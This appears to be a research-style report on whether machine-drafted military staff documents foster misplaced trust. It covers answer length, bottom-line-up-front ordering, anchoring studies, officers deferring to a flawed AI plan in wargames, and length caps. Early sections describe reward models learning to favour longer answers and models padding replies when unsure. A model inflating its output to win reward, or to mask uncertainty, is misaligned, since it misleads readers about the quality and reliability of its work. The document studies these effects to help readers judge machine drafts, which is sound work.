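If a reader gives a draft a 60 per cent chance of being right before she notices its length, her odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If right and wrong drafts are equally likely to be this long, her confidence should stay at 60 per cent. If right drafts are only 0.7 times as likely as wrong ones to be this long, her odds should fall to 1.5 × 0.7, or 1.05, and her confidence to about 51 per cent.

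The same sum can be done with 100 drafts, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong. If 35 per cent of the right drafts and 50 per cent of the wrong ones are long, then 21 right drafts and 20 wrong ones are long. Of those 41 long drafts, 21 are right, or about 51 per cent.

The ratio can also be above 1, for instance if a model writes more when it has better sources. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the ratio was close to 1 by design, so length alone didn't justify the readers' extra confidence.

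This calculation covers only length. A reader who checks a draft's facts should give far more weight to what she finds.

### Why training favours long answers

Developers commonly adjust a language model using human preferences. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and scores new answers. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. If people choose longer answers slightly more often, the reward model can learn to give answers higher scores just for being longer.

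In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained small models on three sets of preferences, and the answers became longer each time. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored each answer only on how close it came to a target length. The table shows how often other language models, standing in for people, judged each trained model's answers better than those from before the training.

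| Preference data | Average length before and after normal training (tokens) | Wins after normal training | Wins after length-only training |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 100, then 230 | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 203, then 257 | 58% | 59% |
| Conversation | 59, then 94 | 63% | 64% |

Training on length alone worked about as well as training on preferences, at least according to these judges, who may have favoured longer answers. The original bias was mild, since always picking the longer answer would have matched the recorded preferences only 56 to 63 per cent of the time. But a reward model learns length much more easily than accuracy.

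These results are historical, since they come from small models of 2023. Singhal and colleagues also showed that developers could sometimes correct the problem. When they balanced the technical data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the trained model wrote shorter answers and the judges preferred them. No remedy worked on all three datasets.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the bias remains in current models, because developers seldom publish their preference data. But current models can keep their answers short on request. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, instructions alone cut the average reply from 294 words to 55.

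### Rambling when unsure

Models may also write more when they don't know the answer. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) call this "verbosity compensation" in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* and compare it to human hesitation. They gave 14 models questions whose correct answers were at most three tokens long and told them to be as concise as possible. They counted any reply longer than three tokens as verbose.

All 14 models gave some verbose replies. On average, 29 per cent of GPT-4o's replies were verbose, rising to 50 per cent on questions about books and film scripts. Some replies repeated the question or listed several answers to raise the chance of including the right one. One model, asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear, replied "Pig, donkey, rabbit", when the answer was bunny costumes. Another, asked for the size of a dataset, said it was very large.

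On a 100-point scale, verbose replies scored about 12 points lower on average than concise ones. The scoring method counted how much of the correct answer appeared anywhere in the reply, which if anything favoured longer replies. Separate measures of the models' uncertainty also rose with length. There were exceptions. For example, Claude 3 Haiku scored 9 points higher on one set of questions when it was verbose.

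We can roughly estimate the likelihood ratio from these results. About a third of the replies were verbose, and these scored 42 on average, while concise replies averaged 55. If we treat the scores as the share of answers that were right, the ratio for a verbose reply is about 0.7, the same as in the example above.

A staff shouldn't apply that number to its own drafts, because the models date from 2024 and a four-token reply is very different from a running estimate. Zhang and colleagues also asked for the shortest possible answer, so extra words suggested that something had gone wrong. When an officer asks for a full estimate, the request and the template largely determine the length, so length is a much weaker sign that the model was unsure.

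### Twenty pages instead of three

An exercise at the U.S. Army's Command and General Staff College shows how much longer military products can become. *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a two-week simulation in which 61 students acted as the staff of the 25th Infantry Division and a language model played the corps headquarters above them. A single medical service officer with little targeting experience controlled the model, which produced intelligence updates, damage assessments and guidance for the students.

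Intelligence and executive summaries for the exercise had rarely exceeded three pages in earlier years, but with the model they averaged 20. Thad Weist, the retired lieutenant colonel who wrote the article, presents this as greater depth. The longer versions included an updated commander's intent, guidance on moving close air support and a range of civil problems. Some of this was probably useful, since the purpose was to give a whole division staff something to react to. But Weist warns that relying too much on such models risks "voluminous but shallow products", and he gives no figures on accuracy or on how much of the 20 pages the students read. The faculty also fed the model's summaries back into the system for reference, so a mistake in one could have carried over into the next.

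At 500 words a page and 240 words a minute, three pages take about 6 minutes to read and 20 pages take about 42, not counting time spent checking anything. An officer who still has only six minutes can read the first three pages of the new version and must take the other 17 on trust. If the draft follows BLUF, those three pages contain the conclusion, and much of the evidence comes later.

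## Does reading the conclusion first make it harder to reject?

Reading the conclusion first probably makes a wrong answer harder to reject when the reader stops there, and people often stop once they have an answer. Results are mixed for readers who go on to read the evidence. In a 2026 shopping experiment, machine-written summaries had more influence when people read them before the customer reviews. But a well-known model of how people revise their beliefs predicts that what they read last often influences them most, so moving a recommendation to the end could make it more influential.

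### Three ways a first conclusion could stick

Suppose a machine-drafted intelligence summary opens with "The enemy will attack in the north." The second page reports that bridging equipment is moving north, which supports the conclusion, and that fuel trucks are moving south, which counts against it. The commander accepts the conclusion, which turns out to be wrong.

She may have anchored on the first line, meaning that she read both pages and understood that the trucks suggested a southern attack, but lowered her confidence in a northern attack too little. She may instead have read the evidence as confirmation, for instance by deciding that the trucks were a deception because she already expected the attack in the north. Psychologists call this information distortion. Or she may have stopped after the first line and never learned about the trucks.

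Her decision is the same in all three cases, so researchers who recorded only decisions couldn't tell the cases apart. The table shows what else they would need to record.

| Explanation | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | Readers judge each piece of evidence the same way in either order, but those who saw the conclusion first end up closer to it |
| Reading evidence as confirmation | Readers who have seen the conclusion rate the report about the trucks as less damaging to it than other readers do |
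| Stopping early | Reading records show that people skip the second page, and the order effect disappears when everyone has to read it |

The remedies differ too. Putting the conclusion last might help a commander who anchors on it, but one who wants only the answer can turn straight to the last page. BLUF (bottom line up front) exists partly so that busy readers can stop early, which does no harm when the conclusion is right.

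### Why the last item often counts most

In 1992 the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the belief-adjustment model, which describes how people revise a belief as they read one item of evidence after another. Belief runs from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and each item has a strength between −1 and +1. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) gives the version for judging whether a claim is true:

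new belief = old belief + weight × strength.

An item against the claim has a weight equal to the old belief, so it moves a confident reader further than a doubtful one. An item in favour has a weight of 1 minus the old belief, which is the room that belief still has to rise. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) describe this as a contrast or surprise effect in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*.

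Now suppose a reader starts at 0.5 and reads one item of strength +0.6 and another of strength −0.6.

| Order | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|
| Support, then objection | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| Objection, then support | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

The same two items leave one reader thinking the claim is probably false and another thinking it is probably true. If the items were equal and opposite, a reader who followed Bayes' rule would finish at 0.5 in either order.

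The gap between the two results is 0.36, the product of the two strengths (0.6 × 0.6), and doesn't depend on where the reader started. Two items of strength 0.2 would produce a gap of only 0.04. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports experiments that fit this pattern. When the evidence conflicted, the last item counted more, and this effect grew as the items moved further apart. The effect persisted even after training to help participants understand the task.

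*Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) notes that the model predicts no order effect when all the evidence points the same way. For example, two supporting items of strength 0.6 and 0.3 raise belief from 0.5 to 0.86 in either order. Order should therefore matter most in drafts with conflicting evidence, where a careful reader also has the best chance of catching a wrong conclusion.

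To apply the model to BLUF, we can give the machine's conclusion a strength of +0.6 and the best objection to it a strength of −0.6. A commander who reads the conclusion first finishes at 0.32, and one who reads it last finishes at 0.68. On these assumptions, BLUF makes a wrong conclusion easier to reject. A recommendation at the end of a staff study has the advantage of being the last thing the commander reads.

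The calculation assumes that the commander reads the objection and treats the conclusion as evidence in its own right. If the conclusion only restates facts from elsewhere in the draft, it should hardly change her mind, wherever it is placed.

Hogarth and Einhorn also described when the first item should have the most influence. Someone who reads a few simple items and gives a single judgment at the end tends to start from the first item and make one adjustment, usually too small, for everything after it. Early items also have more influence in a long series, because later ones change the reader's judgment less and less. In *Number averaging behavior* (1970), for example, people saw a series of numbers and guessed the average only at the end, and the early numbers had more weight in their guesses than the later ones. With complex evidence, however, people tend to work through the items one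 at a time even if they give only one judgment, and the model again predicts that the last item will have the most influence.

By this reasoning, a commander who reads a half-page summary and decides once is most likely to hold on to its first line. An intelligence officer who revises an estimate after every report is more likely to give the latest report too much weight. The length and complexity of a 20-page machine draft favor opposite tendencies.

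In a later version of the model, readers can compare each piece of evidence with a standard higher than zero. Weak support for a claim can then lower belief in it, because the reader expected something better. A confident opening conclusion might raise that standard. If "The enemy will attack in the north" were followed by only one vague report, the commander could end up less convinced than if she had read the report alone.

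### A summary before or after the reviews

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, directly tested the placement of machine-written summaries. They asked 278 adults in the United States to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and rubbish bags for a friend. Everyone began with the product description from Amazon. Some people then read an AI summary of customer reviews, followed by four real reviews. Others read the reviews before the summary. After each step, participants rated their attitude to the product and their likelihood of buying it, both on five-point scales.

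The researchers edited Amazon's summaries by hand to make a positive and a negative version of each. Every participant saw four products, one for each combination of positive or negative summary and positive or negative reviews, so the summary and reviews disagreed for two of the four.

Wang and colleagues measured a source's influence as how far people's ratings moved towards it from the ratings they gave just before reading it. On average, the summaries moved attitudes by 0.64 points and purchase intentions by 0.61. Summaries read before the reviews moved attitudes by 0.50 points more than summaries read after them, and purchase intentions by 0.44 points more. The table shows the average movements calculated from the paper's statistical model.

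| | Summary read first | Summary read second |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude, all summaries | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Attitude, positive summaries | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Attitude, negative summaries | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| Purchase intention, all summaries | 0.82 | 0.38 |

Most of the order effect came from negative summaries. The influence of the reviews hardly depended on when people read them, although the researchers hadn't planned this comparison by source.

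Wang and colleagues conclude that people anchor on whichever source they see first, but their figures support this only for the summaries. When they pooled the two sources, reading the summary first raised the average influence on attitudes by 0.25 points, half the effect for summaries alone. We would expect this if order made no difference to the reviews. If being read first had helped both sources equally, the two effects would have cancelled out in the pooled figure.

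The belief-adjustment model doesn't explain the result for summaries either. In the example above, a supporting item of strength 0.6 moves belief by 0.30 when it comes first. When it comes second, it moves belief by 0.48 after an objection and by 0.12 after an equally strong item on its own side, which also averages 0.30. The sources in the experiment agreed half the time, so the model predicts that a source's average influence doesn't depend on its position. The reviews fit this prediction, but the summaries had more than twice as much influence on attitudes when they came first.

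Reading a summary first didn't stop people from changing their minds after reading the reviews. When the summary and reviews disagreed, participants changed their attitude after reading the reviews in 77 per cent of cases and after reading the summary in 54 per cent. They also tended to underrate the summaries. The summary changed their attitude more than the reviews did in about 28 per cent of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful in only about 16 per cent. Officers asked whether the opening conclusion of a machine-drafted document had swayed them might similarly underestimate its effect.

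Applying this result to military drafts calls for caution because the experiment can't show misplaced trust. A dog leash has no correct rating, and someone who moved towards an accurate summary responded sensibly.

The second source also started from a rating that the first had already changed. If bad reviews had pushed a rating down to 2, a negative summary could lower it by only one more point. Wang and colleagues adjusted for the previous rating, but they used the same adjustment for positive and negative sources, even though a high rating has more room to fall than to rise. The limited room on the scale probably isn't the whole explanation, because the reviews faced the same limits when they came second but still lost little influence.

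Another possibility is that people learn little from a summary after reading the reviews, but still learn details from the reviews after reading a summary. This could happen without anchoring. The same would apply to a staff paper, where a conclusion at the end would have less influence on a commander because she had already learned what she needed from the evidence.

### Experts with a machine's estimate in front of them

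Shoppers have little expertise and little at stake. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, on a task with a right answer. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later they judged the same images again with an AI program's estimate on the screen. In each round they did half of the images against a ten-second countdown. The program was an image detector, not a language model, and it was very accurate on only about half of the images.

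The experts' average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 with the AI's help, and from 15.3 to 12.2 under the countdown. In their final estimates, the experts gave a weight of 0.55 to their own earlier estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. An expert who first said 20 per cent and then saw an AI estimate of 40 per cent would end at about 29 per cent (ignoring the constant in the statistical model). The AI's weight rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it.

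A small shift can change a decision if it crosses a threshold. Rosbach and colleagues set theirs at 25 per cent tumour cells, the minimum for one type of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assisted judgments, the expert's estimate crossed this threshold to the side the AI's estimate was on. Although the AI reduced the average error, these changes corrected 29 mistakes and turned 38 right answers into wrong ones. Nineteen of the wrong changes happened with the countdown and 19 without it, but the average error in those cases was 28 points with it and 19 without. With so few cases, that difference is only suggestive.

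A weight of 0.44 isn't irrational in itself. If two independent estimates are equally good, the best policy is to give each a weight of 0.5, and Rosbach and colleagues note that people usually move only about 30 per cent of the way towards advice. It is more worrying that experts still moved towards the AI's estimate, though less strongly, when it was further from the truth than their own. More experienced experts relied on the AI a little less.

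The experiment also had no group that judged the images twice without AI. An expert could get closer to the right answer just by looking at an image again, and so closer to an accurate AI estimate without ever seeing that estimate. The weight of 0.44 may therefore overstate the AI's influence.

The researchers didn't vary the order, so the study can't show whether an AI estimate has more influence when it comes first. It does show that experts can follow a wrong figure even after making their own judgment, and that haste may increase the figure's influence. A commander who opens a draft without her own estimate has less to compare its opening conclusion with than these pathologists had.

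### Stopping at the answer

*First Impressions* required participants to read both sources. Outside an experiment, many people would never read the second. Google places AI-written summaries at the top of many search pages, much as BLUF places the conclusion at the top of a memo. Researchers have tracked what people do after seeing these summaries.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 US adults, who made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. About 18 per cent of the searches produced an AI summary, typically 67 words long.

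| What the user did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | n/a |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Very few people checked the summary's sources, and most participants in the earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a link either. But the gap between the two kinds of page could come from differences in the searches themselves. Google showed a summary for 60 per cent of searches that began with a question word, and someone who only wants to know the height of a mountain has little reason to read further.

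Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) followed up on the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. They found that the differences remained after controlling for the length and form of each search and for individual habits, but they warn that observational data can't establish cause and effect.

A randomised experiment provides better evidence. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), more than 1,000 people installed a browser extension for two weeks. The main comparison was between 396 people who used Google as normal and 374 whose extension removed the AI summaries. On searches that would normally produce a summary, people who saw it clicked on an average of 0.38 outside links, compared with 0.61 for those who didn't. People who saw the summary clicked on no outside link in 72 per cent of these searches, compared with 54 per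 cent for the other group. On searches that didn't produce a summary, the two groups behaved alike, which makes it more likely that the summaries caused the difference. In a later analysis, Agarwal (2026) put the fall in clicks at 39.8 per cent, close to the original 38 per cent.

The effect appeared only when the summary was at the top of the page. In those cases, people clicked on 0.32 outside links per search with the summary and 0.60 without it. When the summary was lower down, the figures were 0.68 and 0.69. The summary's position may explain this difference, but so may the type of question, because Google chose where each summary went and may put summaries at the top for questions that a short answer can settle. Agarwal and Sen point out that only random placement could separate the two explanations.

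These findings show that putting an answer first makes people less likely to look further, at least on a search page. It is unclear whether people stopped too soon, because neither research team recorded whether the summaries were right. Even without a summary, about half of the searches in the experiment ended without a click on an outside link. Opening a website also takes more effort than turning a page, and an officer who has to defend a decision has more reason to read on than someone looking up a recipe.

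### What this means for bottom line up front

The belief-adjustment model explains little about a commander who reads only the top of a machine draft, because she never reads a second item. She will be wrong as often as the top line is wrong, however good the evidence on page two. The search experiment suggests that BLUF would lead more people to read this way, but it doesn't show how many would do so on a military staff.

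The case against BLUF is weaker for a commander who reads the whole draft. The shopping experiment gives some reason to think that a machine's conclusion has more influence when it comes first, but it also suggests that specific evidence keeps most of its force after a summary. Putting the conclusion last might reduce its influence, as it did for the AI summaries, or increase it, as the belief-adjustment model predicts when a strong objection comes just before it.

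Participants in the shopping experiment and the pathology study didn't rate individual pieces of evidence, so neither study can show whether people read later facts as confirmation. None of the studies compared the same conclusion at the top and bottom of a document to see whether readers accepted it when it was wrong. It is therefore unclear whether BLUF affects how well readers tell right answers from wrong ones or only makes them more willing to accept any answer. Experiments with military readers, and others that delay a machine's recommendation, come closer to testing this.

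## Do officers and intelligence analysts show the same effects?

Officers and intelligence analysts probably show some of the same effects. Air-defence officers made different decisions when they received the same facts in a different order, so military experience doesn't remove order effects. The first information had the most influence only in some cases, depending on whether officers could explain away the latest item. In accounts of recent wargames and exercises, some officers deferred to a flawed machine plan and others caught a model's errors. None of these accounts includes a measure of how often officers accept a draft that is wrong.

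### The evidence for BLUF among officers

BLUF has experimental support among officers, mainly as a way to save time. In 1989, Suchan and Colucci compared how naval officers read memos in "high-impact" and "bureaucratic" styles. Booher and Waisanen (2008) report in *Introducing Professional Writing Skills to Future Naval Officers* that readers finished the high-impact version faster, understood it better and had less need to reread it. Booher and Waisanen were Navy lieutenants whose project Suchan helped to supervise, so their assessment isn't independent.

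The styles differed in many ways besides the position of the conclusion. High-impact writing also includes a "contract sentence", which lists the points that follow, in order.

| Feature | High-impact style | Bureaucratic style |
|---|---|---|
| Main point | In the first paragraph | In the middle or the last paragraph |
| Contract sentence | Straight after the main point | None |
| Layout | Short paragraphs, bold headings, lists | Long paragraphs, few headings or lists |
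| Sentences | Short and simple | Long, with several clauses |
| Verbs | Active | Passive, often with no stated subject |
| Words | Concrete, with "I" and "you" | Abstract, with no personal pronouns |

Any of these features could have saved the officers time. Suchan (1989), in *Investigative Report Writing*, cites research in which breaking text into lists and similar divisions raised reading speed by 18 per cent, so layout alone might explain much of the gain. He also notes that Fielden and Dulek, two early advocates of putting the bottom line first, relied on internal studies at IBM and the experiences of senior executives, and had done no empirical research themselves.

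In 1993 Rogers and Brown tested whether Army officers followed a written instruction to pick up some additional materials. Booher and Waisanen report that more officers complied when the instruction was in the high-impact style. This was a test of reliance, but the same style may also make officers more likely to follow a mistaken instruction.

In *The Effect of High-Impact Writing on Decision Making*, Suchan (1998) compared high-impact reports with the bureaucratic reports that were the norm in a medium-sized federal agency. Readers of the high-impact reports didn't make significantly better decisions. Many found these reports abnormal, which distracted them from the content. The style may have had little effect on judgment, or its unfamiliarity may have cancelled out a benefit. The Army has taught BLUF since the 1980s, so an evidence-first memo might now distract its officers instead.

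Suchan and Colucci also suggested why reading was faster. In Booher and Waisanen's summary, they argued that an opening conclusion and a contract sentence give readers a mental model of the document, which limits how they interpret the rest. They thought this helped readers classify each fact quickly and make fewer inferences. It probably does help when the conclusion is right, but if the conclusion is wrong, the same mental model could lead a commander to dismiss contrary facts, such as the fuel trucks heading south. Tests of reading speed, comprehension and compliance can't show whether this happens.

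### The same facts in a different order

Experiments with air-defence crews give the clearest evidence of order effects among officers. A crew operating the Patriot missile system has to decide whether an aircraft on its radar is friendly or hostile, and whether to fire. In *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, Adelman and Bresnick (1995) tested Patriot officers in the simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas, giving them the same information in different sequences. Under certain conditions, the sequence changed how the officers identified the aircraft and what action they took against it.

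Adelman, in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, describes how the order of information could change how experienced officers interpreted it, and therefore what they concluded. This was true of both officers working alone and two-person teams, so adding a second reader isn't a complete safeguard. The most recent information prevailed unless the officers could explain it away, in which case the first information did.

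Suppose an aircraft sends a friendly identification signal and then strays out of the corridor reserved for friendly flights. The crew tracking it can blame damage or bad weather and keep treating it as friendly. If the crew first sees an unidentified aircraft outside the corridor, it may become suspicious and dismiss a later friendly signal as a trick. In both cases the crew keeps its first impression. But if the aircraft then bombs the airfield, the crew has no innocent explanation left and judges the aircraft by that last act.

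This looks more like reading evidence as confirmation than like anchoring, because the same fact meant different things to the officers in different orders.

It also helps explain when a conclusion at the top of a draft might keep its influence. In the earlier belief-adjustment example, a reader who met the objection last finished at 0.32, and one who met it first finished at 0.68. If the reader who meets it last explains most of it away, so that its strength falls from 0.6 to 0.1, she finishes at 0.72. The order effect then reverses, provided the objection keeps its full strength for the other reader, who met it before she had a theory to defend. With these numbers, the objection has to lose more than three-quarters of its strength for the first item to have the advantage.

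A machine draft can explain away contrary evidence for its reader. For example, "Fuel trucks are moving south, probably as a deception" reports the contrary evidence and gives a reason to discount it. The 20-page summaries in the Army staff-college exercise were long enough to include many such explanations. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a model that has already written a conclusion may go on to write text that fits it.

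### Holding on to an early judgment

Intelligence analysts usually work with evidence that arrives over hours or days. In *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989) gave Army intelligence analysts a realistic battlefield scenario and asked them which route the enemy would most likely take and how confident they were. The analysts then reconsidered their answers after receiving updated intelligence reports, which contained some items that supported their early decision and others that contradicted it. Later writers generally cite the study as an example of analysts holding on to an early hypothesis.

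On that reading, the analysts did the opposite of what the belief-adjustment model predicts for people who revise their beliefs one step at a time. The evidence may explain the difference, because reports about ground forces are often ambiguous and an analyst can treat almost any contrary report as a deception, a delay or an observer's mistake. By Adelman's account of the Patriot crews, first impressions should prevail under these conditions.

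Stating a decision and a level of confidence before seeing the updates may also have affected the analysts' responses, because people may defend a position once they have put it on record. A commander who opens a machine draft has made no such commitment, because the conclusion is the model's. She may find it easier to drop than one of her own, at least until she has briefed it to someone else and so committed herself to it.

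Navy officers have made a similar mistake in simulated air-defence scenarios. Some commanding officers and tactical action officers, who direct a warship's response to threats, kept their first assessment of a threat through the whole scenario regardless of new information. Some also judged a radar contact by old intelligence or by their memory of similar contacts. These observations don't compare different orders of information, so they can't show that another order would have helped.

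### Officers working with language models

The clearest account of officers deferring to a flawed machine plan comes from the U.S. Army War College. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame played on 18 July 2025 during a course for theatre army staff officers. One team had access to Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using Donovan. Once the organisers allowed it, the officers immediately asked Donovan for solutions.

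Donovan's first recommendation looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. About 30 minutes into the game, the players realised that the plan would not work. One team member still deferred to the system, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the recommendation anchored the team, delayed its adjustments and nearly made it lose the game.

This is a plausible example of misplaced trust, but it concerns one team and one plan. Wilcox and Metcalf don't report how a similar team performed without Donovan, and human planners overlook resource limits too. They describe their evidence as anecdotal. The team did find the flaw, so the machine's advice delayed the correction but didn't prevent it. GPT-4o is well behind current models, which may make fewer mistakes of this kind. The officer's remark is a more lasting concern, because people may defer even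 more to a model that is usually right.

A second exercise at the War College suggests the opposite. On 1 July 2025, student strategists prepared US policy for a Chinese cyberattack, and their final proposal was far less aggressive than the machine's first recommendation. The machine's answer may still have anchored them, since they might have proposed something even milder without seeing it. Testing this would have required a comparison group that never saw the answer.

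Wilcox and Metcalf tell this story for a different reason. Taiwan did not come up in the scenario, the students' papers or their proposals, and the machine didn't prompt the students to consider it. A reader who checks every statement in a draft may still miss what it leaves out, whether the format is BLUF or evidence-first.

The Marine Corps Command and Staff College collected more systematic data, though on a different question. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes how a small number of students used a language model in four planning exercises during the 2024–25 academic year. The college surveyed the students, and the vendor tracked how much they used the tool. The students used it most in the early stages, especially mission analysis, and often preferred to ask one another instead of the model.

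Students were also more likely to use the tool outside their own field. One artillery officer said he was much keener to consult it when the exercise gave him a job in logistics or information. Students working within their specialties tended to find the answers redundant. Using a general assistant this way is sensible, but officers may consult a model most often when they are least able to spot its mistakes. The surveys and usage figures don't show whether students accepted wrong answers.

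Three staff officers of the 101st Airborne Division's 3rd Brigade give the most reassuring account, in an article for the Modern War Institute. Their brigade used several AI tools at a training centre at Fort Polk, Louisiana, and produced three complete operations orders in roughly 23 hours each. The drafts contained incorrect unit names, inverted phase lines (the lines on a map that coordinate an advance) and invented control measures. Some travel-time estimates were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The officers say the section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to treat the AI output as validated.

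The officers' account shows that a trained staff can find serious errors in polished machine text, but not how reliably it does so. We know only about the errors that someone caught. The officers don't say how many errors the section chiefs found or how many the drafts contained, so if the chiefs found ten, that could be all of them or only a third.

For one order, the Fort Polk staff could also check the machine's draft against a plan they had made themselves. The lead plans officer stood at a map and described the operation aloud for about 20 minutes, with help from intelligence and fire support officers. A tool turned the transcript into a draft order half an hour later. At the War College, the machine's plan came first, and the team had to find its flaws without a plan of their own for comparison. This may explain why the two staffs fared differently, although the tools, tasks and officers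 also differed.

### Reasons to expect officers to differ

Most of the experiments on machine answers used online volunteers or shoppers, who had little training and nothing at stake. Officers may do better because they know the subject, are trained to judge evidence and must answer for the result. An engineer officer who has driven over a bridge doesn't need a draft to know whether it will carry tanks. Wilcox and Metcalf add that a person, not the machine, will brief the plan and be responsible for the consequences.

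Knowing the subject is probably the best protection against misplaced trust, but few readers know every subject in a document. An engineer may know the bridge but not whether the fuel figures on the next page are right. A commander reads across every specialty, so she depends on section chiefs to check the parts she can't. If they used the model because they too were outside their field, her trust in them may be misplaced.

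The evidence on training is mixed. The order of information changed the Patriot officers' decisions even though they were experienced in the task. Specific training in critical thinking may help more. Cohen, Freeman and colleagues tested such a course in an experiment with officers, reported in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*. The training didn't lower the officers' confidence in their evaluations or make them oversensitive to new information. That is useful if the officers also become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

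Being accountable for a decision gives an officer a reason to check the draft behind it. But it may also make following the machine feel safer, because she can say "the system recommended it" if things go wrong. An organisation that punishes people for overriding a tool, but not for following it, would encourage officers to follow it.

Time pressure probably makes officers more like the readers in the experiments. The pathologists in the earlier study gave more weight to an AI estimate when they had only ten seconds to judge an image. The three Fort Polk officers argue that machine drafting eases the pressure by giving a staff more time to think. It will if the staff keeps the time it saves, but if higher headquarters responds by asking for orders sooner, the staff will be under the same pressure and have more text to check.

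Rank may make a wrong draft harder to challenge. A captain who doubts a model's estimate can delete it, but once a colonel has approved the top line, the captain has to contradict the colonel. None of the exercise accounts measured this. Rank could also help, if a senior officer asks a blunt question that exposes an unsupported conclusion.

A less obvious risk is that officers may trust a familiar format out of habit. The U.S. Army told its leaders to make BLUF an office rule, so an officer today may associate the format with competent work. Booher and Waisanen add that junior officers often learn to write by copying documents that their command has already accepted. A language model can also copy these documents, and its draft will look like the ones the commander usually approves.

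Suchan studied experienced officials who decide security clearances. They had heavy caseloads, and investigators filled much of each report with standard paragraphs. The officials recognised these at once, skimmed them and went on looking for damaging information. They had learned that stock wording meant the investigator had found nothing unusual, so skimming it saved time. A language model can put any finding into stock wording, including a wrong one, so an officer with the same habit may skim past an error.

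None of these studies tested whether moving a machine-written conclusion from the top of a draft to the bottom changes how often officers accept it when it is wrong. The Patriot experiments varied the order of facts about an aircraft, not the position of a written recommendation. The memo studies moved the conclusion, but they also changed the wording and layout, and they predate language models. In the wargames and exercises, officers used real models, but nobody compared different orderings of the text.

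## Do length caps reduce misplaced trust?

A length cap probably reduces misplaced trust a little, but only because it makes readers less likely to accept any draft, including a correct one. It can also change what the model writes. In a 2025 test, most models were worse at resisting misinformation when asked for brief answers, though a 2026 study found that brevity raised accuracy on some problems. Caps seem safest when they remove padding but keep the facts that could prove the conclusion wrong.

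### Ways to impose a cap

The easiest way to cap an answer's length is to state the limit in the prompt. *How to Become the AI-Empowered Iron Major* (Champion, 2025) includes prompts for staff officers to copy. One is for a three-paragraph executive summary of a meeting, and another is for a commander's media talking points on an earthquake in Hawaii, short enough to fit on a 5×8 index card.

A person can see when a card is full, but a model has to estimate how many words will fit. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) recommends specifying length as a word count, an upper limit or a range, or as a very small number of sentences or paragraphs. A card holds roughly 250 words of ordinary type, so an officer who wants an answer that fits on one would do better to ask for "no more than 200 words".

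| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | "No more than 200 words" | The model may ignore it |
| Developer's verbosity setting | Low, medium or high | It sets a tendency, with no fixed limit |
| Page limit in the template | A one-page memorandum | Writers can shrink the type or drop the evidence |
| Cutting by an editor | A chief of staff trims the draft | The editor may cut the part that shows the error |

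The U.S. Army's course for sergeants limits most correspondence to one page and staff papers to one or two. A writer who needs more room should attach short enclosures to a short cover document. This limits how much the commander reads first without removing the evidence.

Current models differ widely in how well they keep to a length limit. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, a cap cut GPT-6 Astra's typical brief from 7,084 words to 2,333 and GPT-5.4's from 5,898 to 2,111. Under the cap, Claude Opus 5 still wrote 3,654 words and Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 5,239. If a staff changes models, the same instruction may therefore produce a brief twice as long.

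Software can also stop a model after a fixed number of tokens, the word fragments that models generate. This is a poor way to shorten a document, because the limit doesn't change how the model writes before reaching it, and the text may end mid-argument. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), raising the token limit alone didn't make answers longer, and the researchers had to specify the desired length in the prompt.

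An editor can choose what to cut, which helps if she knows the subject. But a hurried editor will trim from the end, which is often where the evidence is in a BLUF (bottom line up front) draft.

### When a more doubtful reader is worth having

In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, shorter explanations lowered readers' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. If length caps work the same way, readers will accept fewer wrong drafts but also fewer right ones. Whether a cap is worthwhile then depends on how often the drafts are right and how much harm results from accepting a wrong draft or rejecting a right one.

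Suppose a staff receives 100 machine drafts, 90 of them correct, and a length cap lowers the acceptance rate for both correct and incorrect drafts by 10 percentage points. The staff then rejects nine more correct drafts and accepts one fewer incorrect draft. The cap is worthwhile only if accepting an incorrect draft does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

More generally, let *a* be the probability that a draft is right and *d* the fall in acceptance. For each draft, the cap saves (1 − *a*) × *d* × the cost of accepting a wrong draft. It loses *a* × *d* × the cost of rejecting a right one. The *d* cancels, so the cap pays when

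cost of accepting a wrong draft / cost of rejecting a right draft > *a* / (1 − *a*).

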